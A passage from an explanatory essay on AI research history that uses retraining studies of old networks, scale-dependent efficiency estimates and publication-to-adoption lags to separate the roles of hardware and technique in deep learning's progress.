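Conference records could also help show whether prejudice contributed to the decline in neural network papers. If reviewers in the early 2000s rejected neural network papers whose results matched those of accepted kernel papers, it did. If neural network papers became rare only where their results had fallen behind, benchmark performance explains the decline. The accepted papers are public, but conferences of that period generally did not publish the rejected ones. To test Hooker's explanation, historians would also need to know when each laboratory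 bought its first graphics cards for research, and whether its interest in neural networks rose before or after that.

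## Old networks retrained with modern hardware and modern techniques

To separate the effects of modern techniques and modern scale, a researcher can rebuild an old network, give it only one of the two, and measure the difference. Unlike conference records, this kind of retraining can show how well LeCun's digit reader would have worked with dropout but no graphics card, or Bengio's language model with a graphics card but no residual connections.

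### Two techniques at two scales

A full test takes four runs, one for each combination of old or new technique with old or new scale. Scale can mean network size, amount of data or compute. If the old technique at the new scale does nearly as well as the new technique at the new scale, scale was the main limit on that task. If the new technique does nearly as well at the old scale, technique was the main limit. If neither change helps much alone, the task needed both.

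Three studies cover most of these combinations. Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the 1989 zip code network in 2022. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues trained plain networks without convolution on a graphics card in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010). Simeng Sun and Mohit Iyyer rebuilt the 2003 language model in *Revisiting Simple Neural Probabilistic Language Models*. The table gives the number of errors on 2,007 test digits for the zip code network, the error rate on MNIST for the plain networks, and perplexity for the language model. Lower is better for all three measures.

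| | Old scale | New scale |
|---|---|---|
| Old technique | Zip codes 82; MNIST 1.8%; language 216 | Zip codes 54; MNIST not reported; language 128 |
| New technique | Zip codes 32; MNIST 0.7%; language not reported | Zip codes 24; MNIST 0.35%; language 32 |

The two old-scale MNIST figures come from smaller networks that Cireşan's group tested in 2011.

### The zip code network in 2022

Karpathy rebuilt the digit-recognition network that LeCun's group described in 1989. The original digits are probably lost, so he shrank MNIST digits to 16 by 16 pixels and used as many for training and testing as the group had. He also had to guess some details that the 1989 paper left out, such as how the first two layers were connected. His copy misread 82 of the 2,007 test digits, compared with 102 for the original. Training took 90 seconds on a laptop instead of three days on a workstation.

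He then added modern techniques one after another, keeping each as he went on to the next.

| Change | Passes through the data | Errors on 7,291 training digits | Errors on 2,007 test digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23 | 45 | 82 |
| Softmax outputs with a matching error formula | 23 | 0 | 87 |
| Adam, which sets a separate step size for each weight | 23 | 0 | 72 |
| Shifting the images by up to one pixel | 60 | 123 | 43 |
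| Dropout and rectified linear units | 80 | 106 | 32 |

The new error formula let the network fit every training digit, but it did slightly worse on new ones. The network already had enough capacity for the 7,291 training digits and needed more varied examples. Shifting the images added variety and removed 29 of the 50 errors that all the techniques eliminated. Rectified units made little difference when Karpathy tried them alone, so he credited dropout with most of the last step's improvement.

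Nothing in the table required a new chip. The extra passes would have lengthened training on the 1989 workstation from three days to ten to twelve days, which LeCun's group could have tolerated. Karpathy found that extra passes alone did not help much, so a faster computer would have achieved little with the original network and data.

He next tried more data, using 50,000 training digits instead of 7,291. The network then made 54 errors with the old technique and 24 with the modern ones. But the run with the old technique took 100 passes, so the network processed 5 million images instead of 168,000. That would have taken about three months on the workstation, so LeCun's group would have had trouble using all the labelled digits even if they had been free.

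The 60 percent cut in errors from modern techniques probably overstates the improvement on real mail. About three quarters of the mistakes made by LeCun's similar network came from badly cut-out digits or wrong labels, which dropout can't correct. Karpathy also judged every change by the same 2,007 test digits, which favours changes that happen to suit them. The difference between 32 and 24 errors is small enough to be chance.

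He concluded that a time traveller to 1989 would soon have needed a bigger computer. He had run out of easy improvements, and he expected residual connections and batch normalization to matter only in much larger networks. A miniature Transformer with about as many weights and operations did worse than the convolutional network. Chameleon's *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets"* (2023) provides notebooks for rerunning the exercise.

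### Plain networks on a graphics card

Karpathy did not enlarge his network, whereas Cireşan's group changed little except the size of theirs. They suspected that plain deep networks had seemed to fail only because nobody had trained them long enough. They used backpropagation with ordinary gradient descent, without momentum, and a scaled tanh activation function from the 1990s.

The networks started with random weights between −0.05 and 0.05, a simple choice that was good enough because their layers were large. This range has a variance of 1/1,200, which is the value the 1/*n* rule gives for a layer with 1,200 inputs, and most of the layers had between 500 and 2,500. In a layer with 100 inputs, the same range would have cut the signal's variance to a twelfth.

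The group measured training times on a graphics card that was 40 times faster than an ordinary processor of 2010. It estimated that processors in the 1990s had been at least another 20 times slower. For the best network, the arithmetic is

114.5 hours × 40 = 4,580 hours, or about 190 days, on a 2010 processor

190 days × 20 ≈ 10 years on a 1990s processor

This figure is more than twice the four years implied by the peak speed of the group's 2011 program, because it is based on a measured training time. It is slightly too high, since the card sped up the distortion of the training images only tenfold. The table applies the same factors to all five networks.

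| Hidden layers | Weights, millions | Error, percent | Hours on the card | Years on a 1990s processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 0.49 | 23.4 | 2 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 0.46 | 44.2 | 4 |
| 4 | 6.7 | 0.41 | 66.7 | 6 |
| 5 | 12.1 | 0.35 | 114.5 | 10 |
| 9 | 8.9 | 0.44 | 107.7 | 10 |

Nobody would have waited ten years for a result, but most of that time went into removing the last fraction of a percent of error. According to the paper, networks of up to 12 million weights got below 1 percent error in less than two hours, which would have taken about two months on a 1990s processor. A persistent group could have shown around 1998 that plain deep networks can be trained. It would have had little practical reason to do so, because LeNet-5 reached 0.95 percent error in two or three days.

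Cireşan's group concluded that hardware progress "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software", but its own results don't clearly support this. The group trained its networks on digits distorted with the 2003 technique, which is why the first table lists their 0.35 percent error under "new technique". Going by the MNIST figures in that table, the distortions cut the error by a larger factor than the extra size did. There is no run of the 12-million-weight network without distortions, where overfitting would probably have wasted most of the extra size.

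### The language model of 2003

Sun and Iyyer trained their networks on 103 million words of Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 267,000 words. Their copy of Bengio's network had 32 million weights and a perplexity of 216. Enlarging the word vectors and the hidden layer, without changing the technique, lowered the perplexity to 128.2.

The modernized version added residual connections, layer normalization (which is related to batch normalization), dropout, rectified linear units and the Adam optimizer. It also took in the previous 15 words instead of five, plus a summary of the text before them. With 16 layers, it reached a perplexity of 31.7, compared with 25.0 for a Transformer of the same size (lower is better).

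It makes sense to compare these figures by their logarithms. The logarithm of perplexity is the average error that training minimizes, and on this scale a fall from 200 to 100 counts as much as one from 50 to 25. The share due to size alone is

(ln 216 − ln 128.2) / (ln 216 − ln 31.7) = 0.52 / 1.92 ≈ 27 percent

The share would be 48 percent in plain perplexity points, so anyone quoting such a figure should name the scale. The rest of the gain came in two stages.

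| Version | Weights, millions | Perplexity | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32 | 216.0 | |
| Enlarged | 221 | 128.2 | 27% |
| Modernized, one layer | 123 | 52.8 | 46% |
| Modernized, 16 layers | 148 | 31.7 | 27% |

The second stage is the best evidence that technique mattered, because the network improved greatly while losing almost half its weights. Some of the improvement came from scale, though. Sun and Iyyer attribute the original five-word window to the hardware of 2003, and in their tests perplexity fell from 87 to about 40 as the window grew from 3 words to 50.

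The gain from depth, the third stage, depended on both modern hardware and modern techniques. When Sun and Iyyer removed the residual connections from the 16-layer network, perplexity rose to 660, three times that of the small 2003 network. Replacing Adam with plain gradient descent gave a perplexity of 418.5. Someone who trained a 16-layer version in 2003 on a very fast computer, without residual connections, would reasonably have concluded that depth was harmful.

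*Revisiting Simple Neural Probabilistic Language Models* reports in its appendix a training time of 32 hours on four graphics cards. If the cards ran at 30 percent of their theoretical speed, training took about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which would have kept Bengio's 40 processors busy for more than 20 years. Better results in this case required both greater scale and later refinements.

On a test of words that people can guess only from a longer passage, the modernized network got 0.4 percent right, while the Transformer got 30.6 percent. The network's perplexity only partly reflects this weakness. With fewer than 20 previous words to work from, however, the network beat the Transformer. Sun and Iyyer put its first layer into a Transformer and lowered the Transformer's perplexity from 25.0 to 24.1.

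### Why the shares depend on the order

The 27 percent is the share of size when size comes first. A different order can give a different answer, because the total has three parts:

total gain = gain from size alone + gain from technique alone + interaction

Karpathy's experiment tested both the old and the modernized network with and without more data, so it shows exactly how the credit given to data depends on the order of the changes. More data removed 28 errors from the old network but only 8 from the modernized one. Data therefore accounts for 48 percent of the total improvement if it is added first and 14 percent if it is added last. The difference of −20 errors is the interaction, which is counted in the share of whichever change comes second. It is negative because extra digits, shifted digits and dropout all reduce the same overfitting, so using one leaves less for the others to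 reduce.

In the language model, depth and residual connections depend on each other, and either one alone helps very little or does harm. Removing residual connections loses 158 percent of the total gain, and removing Adam loses 134 percent, so these figures can't be added up as shares of the gain.

The language model comparison lacks a run that trains a 32-million-weight network with modern techniques. If that network scored 100, size would account for 60 percent of the gain when added last, and if it scored 60, size would account for 33 percent. The run would take little computing today and would reveal more about 2003 than another large run would.

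More recent work on Transformers found that the gains from different techniques mostly overlapped. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) retrained small language models after reverting one component at a time. They measured each technique's compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed for the same performance. Multiplying the separate gains on the way from an LSTM to a modern Transformer predicted a factor of 21.7, which overestimates the measured factor of 7.9 nearly threefold.

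Gundlach and colleagues found that the choice of optimizer changed the compute needed by less than a factor of two, which casts some doubt on the figure of 418.5 for plain gradient descent. Sun and Iyyer's older design may have depended more on Adam, or plain gradient descent may have needed more careful tuning than it got.

### Other networks, other missing runs

BERT is only a few years old, but it too has been retrained with newer techniques. In *24 Hours on an Old Consumer GPU*, researchers trained it with a tiny fraction of the usual compute. The original recipe then scored 52.0 percent on GLUE, a collection of language tasks, and a modernized recipe scored 78.3. The original BERT, trained with full compute, had scored 80.9. Better techniques thus recovered most of the score lost by using less compute, with changes to the network's design contributing most.

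The modernized recipe left out dropout, although dropout had helped Karpathy. A model trained briefly on plenty of text has no time to overfit, and Gundlach's group also got better LSTMs without dropout. A refinement can therefore help at one scale and hurt at another, so it is hard to estimate how much dropout would have helped in 1989 without specifying the amount of training data.

LSTMs have had the most ambitious retraining. The revivals of 2024 mostly sped up training by removing the gates' dependence on earlier outputs. *ParaRNN* (Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) kept that dependence but calculated the steps in parallel. The method starts with a guess at the states for all steps, replaces the network's equations with linear approximations around that guess, and solves these in parallel to get a better guess. Three repetitions were enough in the experiments. For a text of 512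 steps, each repetition takes about nine parallel rounds, so about 27 rounds replace 512 sequential steps. The program ran up to 665 times faster than the step-by-step calculation.

The group, at Apple, used this method to train networks of about 7 billion weights. An adapted LSTM reached a perplexity of 9.16 (lower is better), and an adapted version of the simpler gated cell from 2014 reached 9.19, compared with 9.55 for a Transformer and 8.62 for Mamba2, a recent recurrent design. Danieli and colleagues take this as proof that classical recurrent networks can compete once the computational barrier is gone.

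That is fair for the core idea but not for the network of 1997. To keep the method's computation manageable, the researchers let each number in a cell's memory depend only on its own past and left the mixing to other layers. They also replaced the attention in a modern Transformer with these cells and borrowed other parts from Mamba. Both scale and technique were new, so the result belongs in the bottom right of the table. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, all four networks scored between 23 and 27 percent, about the level of guessing, so the comparison is a poor guide to the much stronger models in commercial use.

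The parallel calculation combines Newton's method, which is centuries old, with a parallel technique that computer scientists described in 1986. The delay was again partly because nobody had yet applied the idea, although few people would have looked for it before parallel chips became the normal way to train networks.

### A Transformer on a PDP-11

Hobbyists have tried the reverse combination, a new technique on old hardware. Hackaday's *Training A Transformer With 1970s-era Technology* (2026) describes a project to train a Transformer on a PDP-11, a minicomputer line of the 1970s. In a run described in Tom's Hardware's *Veteran Windows dev shows off AI running on 47-year-old PDP-11*, a Transformer on a 6-megahertz machine with 64 kilobytes of memory learned to reverse a series of digits perfectly in about 350 training steps and three and a half minutes.

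This shows that a computer of that time could do all of the Transformer's mathematics. But reversing digits has no practical value, and a programmer can write ordinary code for it in a minute, so a researcher who demonstrated a Transformer doing it in 1979 would have had trouble explaining why it mattered.

A participant in a Hacker News discussion of the project went much further, claiming that a Cray T3E supercomputer of the mid-1990s could have handled the smallest GPT-2, and that hardware "was never the bottleneck". That model has 124 million weights, and training it on 10 billion tokens takes about 7.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. ASCI Red would have needed 80 days at its full benchmark speed, or between nine months and just over two years at 10 to 30 percent of it. The claim is therefore not absurd for a single run by a government laboratory, but it doesn't explain why language models came late, because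 OpenAI's researchers needed many runs to find the design, and the smallest GPT-2 was not good enough to build a product on.

### Hindsight and tuning

All of these studies benefit from hindsight. Karpathy knew which techniques to try, while a researcher in 1989 would have had to find them among many that don't work. Retraining studies also begin when the task is already known to be possible. *Single Headed Attention RNN* (2019), which modernized a recurrent language model, expresses the belief that a task that needs a cluster one year can be done on a consumer machine the next, because more efficient methods usually turn up "once we know it's possible".

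These retraining experiments also use modern compute to tune the old networks. If Karpathy tried 50 versions averaging 60 passes each, his laptop would have needed a little over three hours, and the 1989 workstation would have needed 13 months. The ten to twelve days the workstation would have needed to train his final version therefore leave out most of the computing time required to find it. Sun and Iyyer likewise warn that the energy for tuning and exploratory runs "cannot be ignored".

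Both problems make refinements look more independent of hardware than they were. Testing scale alone by enlarging the old network and changing nothing else has the same effect. A real group with a fast computer in 2003 would have noticed that its 16-layer network failed and spent months finding out why. It might not have invented residual connections, but it would have encountered the problem they solve, which nobody training a network with 60 hidden neurons did.

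## Efficiency gains that appear only at large scale

In "Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition", residual connections helped a 34-layer network but not an 18-layer one. If other methods also help only at large scale, a long lag between a method's invention and its payoff can arise without anyone neglecting the method or making a mistake.

### A better method that looks worse

People usually quote a compute-equivalent gain as a single number, but it can depend on how much compute is available. Gundlach and colleagues therefore define it as a function of compute, f(C). If the old method reaches a given level of performance with compute C, the new method reaches it with C/f(C).

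Take two invented methods whose error rates, in percent, fall as compute grows:

old error = 1,000 / C^(1/4)

new error = 10,000 / C^(1/3)

The new method starts out worse but improves faster as compute increases. With 10¹⁶ FLOP, the old method's error is 0.1 percent. The new method reaches the same error with only 10¹⁵ FLOP, so it is 10 times as efficient. In general, the efficiency gain when the old method uses C FLOP is f(C) = C^(1/4) / 1,000.

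| Compute, FLOP | Old error, percent | New error, percent | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁸ | 10 | 21.5 | 0.1 |
| 10¹² | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10¹⁶ | 0.1 | 0.046 | 10 |
| 10²⁰ | 0.01 | 0.0022 | 100 |

A group limited to 10⁸ FLOP per run will find that the new method makes twice as many errors and will drop it, which is the right decision for every task the group can attempt. If the compute available per run doubles every 18 months, the two methods draw level after 20 years, and the gain reaches 10 after another 20. In that case, lack of compute held the method back, although it would look as if people had ignored a good idea for decades.

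A very careful researcher might have noticed that the new method's error falls faster, by 54 percent between 10⁷ and 10⁸ FLOP, compared with 44 percent for the old method. But to predict the crossover, they would have had to extrapolate that trend over another factor of 10,000 in compute, and few people fitted such curves to neural networks before the late 2010s.

### The Transformer's growing advantage

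In 2024 a group led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research organization, estimated that better algorithms had made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's group tried to find out which improvements were responsible. Its ablations on a Transformer with 3.6 million weights showed a combined gain of only 7.9-fold. Published estimates for three improvements it had not tested raise the gain to about 76-fold, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

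Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes, all with fewer than 30 million weights. To reach a perplexity of about 200, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer. To reach about 80, it needed 29 times as much. After subtracting the error that no model can avoid, they found that the LSTM's error fell in proportion to C^(−0.067) and the Transformer's to C^(−0.093). The gain therefore grows as C raised to the power

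1 − 0.067 / 0.093 ≈ 0.28

which means it nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. Extrapolated to the compute in use in 2017, when the Transformer appeared, it is about 77.

If the two curves are extended downwards, they cross at around 10¹³ FLOP, which would take a machine doing 100 million operations a second about a day. This crossing point is far below the range of the experiments, so it is only an illustration. But if it is roughly right, someone who had invented the Transformer in 1997 and tried it on a workstation would have seen little reason to prefer it.

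Another gain that grows with scale came from correcting a mistake. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI published a rule for dividing compute between a larger network and more training text, and it favoured the larger network. In 2022 a DeepMind group found that both should grow at the same rate, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling after the model the group trained. Under a formula derived by Gundlach's group, the correction improves efficiency by a factor of only 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP, but 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² and about 18 at 10²⁴. The original error came partly from experimenting on small models, where following the wrong rule wasted very little compute.

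For the compute of 2023, which the group puts at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the estimated gains are:

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 |
| Chinchilla scaling | 3.7 |
| Everything whose gain does not depend on scale | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. With only 10¹⁶ FLOP, the whole decade's progress might amount to a factor of 20, less than the factor of 32 that MIT FutureTech attributes to better hardware over ten years. In a summary of the first version of its paper, *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the group suggested that growing compute may cause much of what looks like a steady stream of inventions.

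### How far to trust the estimates

The experiments went up to roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 figures require extrapolating by a factor of about 100,000. If the difference between the two exponents is up to 25 percent larger or smaller, with the curve held fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total ranges from 485 to nearly 36,000. The first version of the paper, from November 2025, extrapolated to 2025 and gave a total of 21,400.

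Gundlach's group also warns that better tuning might help LSTMs at larger sizes, since few people have studied how to scale them. Danieli's adapted LSTM succeeded at 7 billion weights, which is hard to explain if the memory cell itself causes the growing gap. Part of the Transformer's advantage may therefore come from the newer design around the cell.

The 22,000-fold estimate is no more certain. Ho's group fitted a formula that predicts a model's error from its size, training data and year. Whitfill (2025) objected in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this assumes all laboratories in a given year have equally good methods. If laboratories with better methods use more data, or less, the formula misjudges how much of the improvement came from data and how much from methods. In controlled experiments, error falls much faster with added data than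 the formula predicts, with an exponent of about 0.37 instead of 0.04. From this, Whitfill made a "first-pass" estimate that the formula overstates the yearly rate of algorithmic progress about ninefold.

Applying that correction to the whole estimate would reduce 22,000 to its ninth root, about 3. This is less than the 7.9 that Gundlach's group measured on tiny networks, so the correction is probably too large. Whitfill also points out that the bias could run in the other direction. Still, the 22,000 is too uncertain to confirm the 3,360, even though the two roughly match. Ho and others later compared models more directly in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) but had too little data to test whether gains depend on scale.

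Image recognition provides some independent support. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that better methods halved the compute needed to reach 60 percent accuracy every 7.7 months. The halving time was 6.7 months for 80 percent accuracy and 0.67 months for 88 percent. The last figure is shaky because 88 percent was about the limit of the best networks at the time, but progress looked faster at each harder target.

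### Developing, using and recognizing a method

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) divided innovations into those that help at any scale and those that help mainly at large scale. They put the Transformer in the large-scale group and estimated from published results that its efficiency gain was 20- to 50-fold. They put layer normalization and rotary position encoding, a way of representing the distance between words, in the other group, with gains of about 1.7-fold each.

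They tested the division on two language models, with about 50 million and 110 million weights. The table shows the measured gains.

| Method | Expected to help | 50 million weights | 110 million weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention, which skips some earlier words | At large scale | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention, which saves memory | At large scale | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Layer normalization | At any scale | 1.84 | 1.42 |
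| Rotary position encoding | At any scale | 1.87 | 1.35 |

The methods in the top two rows hurt the smaller model and made little difference to the larger one, as Sanderson and colleagues expected. But two sizes are too few to show that these methods would eventually help at larger sizes. The reported losses also don't quite fit the gains, because sparse attention ended with a lower error than the unmodified 110-million-weight model, which should have given it a gain above 1. The methods in the bottom two rows lost some of their advantage as the model grew, so their benefit also depended somewhat on scale.

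The compute needed to develop an innovation is separate from the scale at which its gains appear. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and adds up the compute used in the original papers' experiments. About half of the innovations could have been developed under a cap of either the compute used to train GPT-2 or eight Nvidia H100 chips. Nine needed almost no training compute, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, though some of those nine needed hundreds of chips to test.

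Barnett counts only published experiments, so the totals leave out failed attempts and most later tests on larger models. Researchers with less compute might have used it more sparingly, though. The count also gives every innovation equal weight, whether it saved 5 percent or transformed the field. An amount of compute that is small by 2025 standards was enormous in the 1990s. All the experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight graphics cards, but they would have taken the 1990s supercomputer ASCI Red over a year at its full benchmark speed.

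These results are compatible because developing a method, benefiting from it and recognizing its value take different amounts of compute. The Transformer took fairly little compute to develop, and most of its benefit came later, in much larger models. Chinchilla scaling took about 10²³ FLOP to establish, roughly 2,600 times as much as the Transformer, although its gain in 2023 was only about a hundredth of the Transformer's. A compute cap might therefore allow half of all inventions and still prevent most of the benefit.

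To recognize a better method, researchers have to compare it with alternatives at a scale where the difference stands out from chance and uneven tuning. Mixture-of-experts networks, which send each word through only a few of many sub-networks, date from 1991, but their main successes have come in very large language models. Gundlach's group estimates their efficiency gain at no more than a factor of 2, while Sanderson's group estimates it at 7 to 11. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from August 2026, cites two further studies, with gains of 7 at 10²² FLOP and 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP, both increasing with scale. Since researchers still disagree this much after the method has succeeded, a test on the networks of 1991 would have been a poor guide to its future.

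More compute also makes good methods easier to recognize. In Forethought's example, a badly built Transformer might be 100 times better than an LSTM at today's scale, instead of 1,000 times better, and its advantage would still be obvious. More compute can therefore make up for poor judgement about which ideas to pursue.

### Whether AI researchers would run out of experiments

If AI systems take over much of AI research while the supply of chips stays fixed, these differences affect how much progress those systems can make. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model a loop in which better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps find still better algorithms. They ask when this loop would speed up without more people or compute.

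Epoch's index measures capability by combining many benchmarks into one scale. Raising a model's score by one point takes about 15 percent more algorithmic efficiency. Efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so 15 percent more efficiency has taken about 15 percent more effort. For the loop to speed up, a model that scores one point higher must make research at least 15 percent more productive.

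Engineers at the AI company Anthropic reported that AI had made them four times as productive over a period when the company's models gained 16 points. That is a productivity gain of about 9 percent per point, since 1.09¹⁶ is roughly 4. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the true gain per point even further below the threshold, but they also think the gain per point is rising.

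The 15 percent threshold assumes that algorithmic gains don't depend on scale. An appendix to the paper gives an extreme example of what could happen if they do:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A to 1,000 doesn't increase capability any more until T grows too. Under this model, researchers could invent excellent methods that nobody had enough compute to benefit from.

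Researchers might also lack the compute to tell which methods are excellent. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI spent about 90 percent of its research compute on experiments and other work outside the final training runs. If ten times as many researchers shared the same chips, each would have a tenth of the compute for experiments. They could choose their experiments more carefully or make them smaller, but small experiments would miss methods like those in the top half of Sanderson's table.

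Efficiency gains may still be possible with fixed compute, because researchers have never had much reason to look for methods suited to it. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the gains of the past decade grew with scale partly because everyone expected compute to keep growing. Researchers who knew that it would not grow might look for different methods and find them. Researchers have previously gone years without noticing improvements that need little compute, such as well-chosen starting weights.

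If compute were held fixed today, there would also be far more of it than in the past. The compute for one training run of 10²⁶ FLOP could repeat all the experiments in the original Transformer paper 2.5 million times. Automated researchers would therefore have ample compute to find a new method whose advantage appears at the scale of those experiments. Forethought argues that scale-dependence could raise or lower expectations for progress on fixed compute, since each increase in scale may open up methods that nobody has yet explored.

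In 2026 METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, had AI agents try to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents quickly found cheap improvements, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while human contributors kept finding improvements at an estimated $2,500 of labour for each 1 percent. Further improvements were evidently possible at that scale, so the agents seem to have run short of good ideas before they ran short of compute. Better agents might go further, but one task is little evidence of whether they would find anything as valuable as the Transformer.

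The past decade suggests that more research effort with the same compute would produce many modest gains. Larger gains would depend on whether the benefits of the next important method are visible at 10²⁰ FLOP or only at 10²⁶. Attempts to estimate how well extra labour can replace experimental compute have been inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues propose that laboratories randomly vary the amount of labour and compute each team gets, or at least ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

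## Time from publication to adoption since 2012

Some recent methods went from first preprint to mass product in about a year, while REINFORCE took 30 years. This comparison may exaggerate how much lags have shrunk, because recent methods with long lags have not been adopted yet. As of 2026, a method published in 2024 either was adopted within about two years or has no lag to measure.

### Twelve methods

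In the table, "leading model" means a prominent model that is not from the work that introduced the method. The numbers in parentheses are months since publication.

| Method | What it does | Published | Leading model | Mass product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | Leaves out random neurons during training | Jul 2012 | AlexNet, Oct 2012 (3) | Google photo search, May 2013 (10) |
| Adam | Sets a separate step size for each weight | Dec 2014 | Google's translation network, Sep 2016 (21) | Google Translate, Sep 2016 (21) |
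| Batch normalization | Keeps signals at a steady scale | Feb 2015 | ResNet, Dec 2015 (10) | No clear record |
| Diffusion | Generates images by removing noise | Mar 2015 | Ho and colleagues' model, Jun 2020 (63) | DALL·E 2, Jul 2022 (88) |
| Residual connections | Let signals bypass layers | May 2015 | ResNet, Dec 2015 (7) | Google Translate, Sep 2016 (16) |
| Sparse mixture of experts | Sends each word through a few of many sub-networks | Jan 2017 | Google's GShard, Jun 2020 (41) | Microsoft Translator, Mar 2022 (62) |
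| Transformer | Processes all positions in a text at once | Jun 2017 | GPT, Jun 2018 (12) | Google Search, Oct 2019 (28) |
| Human-feedback training | Learns a reward from people's comparisons | Jun 2017 | InstructGPT, Jan 2022 (55) | ChatGPT, Nov 2022 (65) |
| FlashAttention | Computes attention in blocks that fit a chip's fast memory | May 2022 | LLaMA, Feb 2023 (9) | Meta AI, Apr 2024 (23) |
| Direct preference optimization | Learns from preferred and rejected answers without a reward model | May 2023 | Mixtral Instruct, Dec 2023 (7) | Meta AI, Apr 2024 (11) |
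| Group relative policy optimization | Scores each answer against others to the same question | Feb 2024 | DeepSeek-V2, May 2024 (3) | DeepSeek's app, Jan 2025 (11) |
| Muon | Evens out the size of each update across directions | Oct 2024 | Kimi K2, Jul 2025 (9) | Kimi chatbot, Jul 2025 (9) |

The publication dates for the Transformer and FlashAttention come from Barnett's catalogue of innovations. The others are the dates of the first preprint or, for Muon, the first public posts. Adoption dates come from the developers' papers and announcements. Companies don't announce every component, so some methods may have reached products earlier than the table shows. Most of the recent models in the table are open, because the developers of closed models now publish little about how they train them.

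Adoption was still fast in 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with 1.6 trillion weights that uses Muon and group relative policy optimization. The model also uses manifold-constrained hyper-connections, for which *DeepSeek-V4* cites a paper from the same year. These connections replace the single bypass around each layer with several parallel ones, and limit how the bypasses mix so that the signal can't grow from layer to layer.

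The seven methods from 2012 to 2017 with a known product date took 41 months on average to reach a mass product. The four from 2022 to 2024 took 13.5 months on average, an apparent fall of two thirds.

### Why recent lags look short

Right-censoring is the absence from a sample of cases whose end nobody has observed yet. Suppose that lags never change and are equally likely to be any whole number of years from 1 to 20, with a mean of 10.5. In 2026, an observer would find:

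| Year of publication | Longest visible lag, years | Average visible lag, years | Share adopted so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 20 | 10.5 | 100% |
| 2010 | 16 | 8.5 | 80% |
| 2014 | 12 | 6.5 | 60% |
| 2018 | 8 | 4.5 | 40% |
| 2022 | 4 | 2.5 | 20% |

The average visible lag falls by half a year for each later year of publication, although nothing has sped up.

Tracking every method for the same length of time after publication removes this illusion. For every year in the table, 20 percent of the methods published reached a product within four years. This share must be calculated from all published methods, including those nobody has adopted. Dividing by only the adopted methods would give 20 percent (4 of 20) for 2006 but 50 percent (4 of 8) for 2018.

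Survival analysis also uses the information from longer waits. It was developed for medical studies in which some patients are still alive at the end. For each year after publication, it divides the number of methods adopted in that year by the number still waiting and still under observation. In an example with 20 methods from 2006 and 20 from 2018, 16 of the 40 have been adopted after eight years, so 60 percent are still waiting. The 12 unadopted methods from 2018 then leave the calculation because their later history is unknown. In the ninth year, one of the 12 remaining methods from 2006 is adopted, which leaves 60 × 11/12 = 55 percent waiting. The tenth year brings this to 50 percent, so the estimated median lag is about ten years, which is correct. Averaging the 28 visible lags would give 8.8 years instead of the true 10.5. Survival analysis assumes that the newer group would have continued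 like the older one, so it can't detect a change that affects only long waits.

Muon is 24 months old, so a rough version of this test on the twelve methods counts only those that reached a product within 24 months. Of the seven older methods, only dropout, Adam and residual connections did so, taking about 16 months on average. The four recent methods averaged 13.5 months. Most of the apparent fall in adoption time therefore comes from the slow older methods, above all diffusion, mixture of experts and human-feedback training. The table can't yet include a method published in 2023 that will take seven years to reach a product.

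The four recent methods are also all refinements that developers can add to an existing Transformer or its training, while the older group includes new designs and new purposes. Refinements such as dropout and residual connections were already spreading quickly between 2012 and 2016. Adoption may have sped up more before 2012 than after it, since well-scaled starting weights were still uncommon twelve years after *Efficient BackProp* recommended them.

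### Lags from paper to patent

Patents provide much larger samples, but many studies of them have the same problem. *Measuring artificial intelligence* (2022) reports that citations to AI patents from the 1990s came an average of 13.7 years after the patent, compared with 9.8 years for patents from the 2000s and 4.3 years for those from the 2010s. The study attributes the fall to its data ending in 2019.

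Some researchers study "sleeping beauties", papers that receive few citations for years and then many. In *Sleeping Beauties Cited in Patents*, van Raan (2016) examined such papers published from 1980 to 1994 that had received few citations for ten years. Between the earliest and latest groups, the average wait for a first patent citation fell from 14.7 to 10.1 years in chemistry, and from 12.4 to 9.1 in engineering and computer science. But the earliest papers had about 30 years to receive a patent citation, and the latest only about 20. Some of the older papers waited up to 29 years, longer than any paper from 1994 could have been observed. Van Raan urged caution because the waits varied so much within each group.

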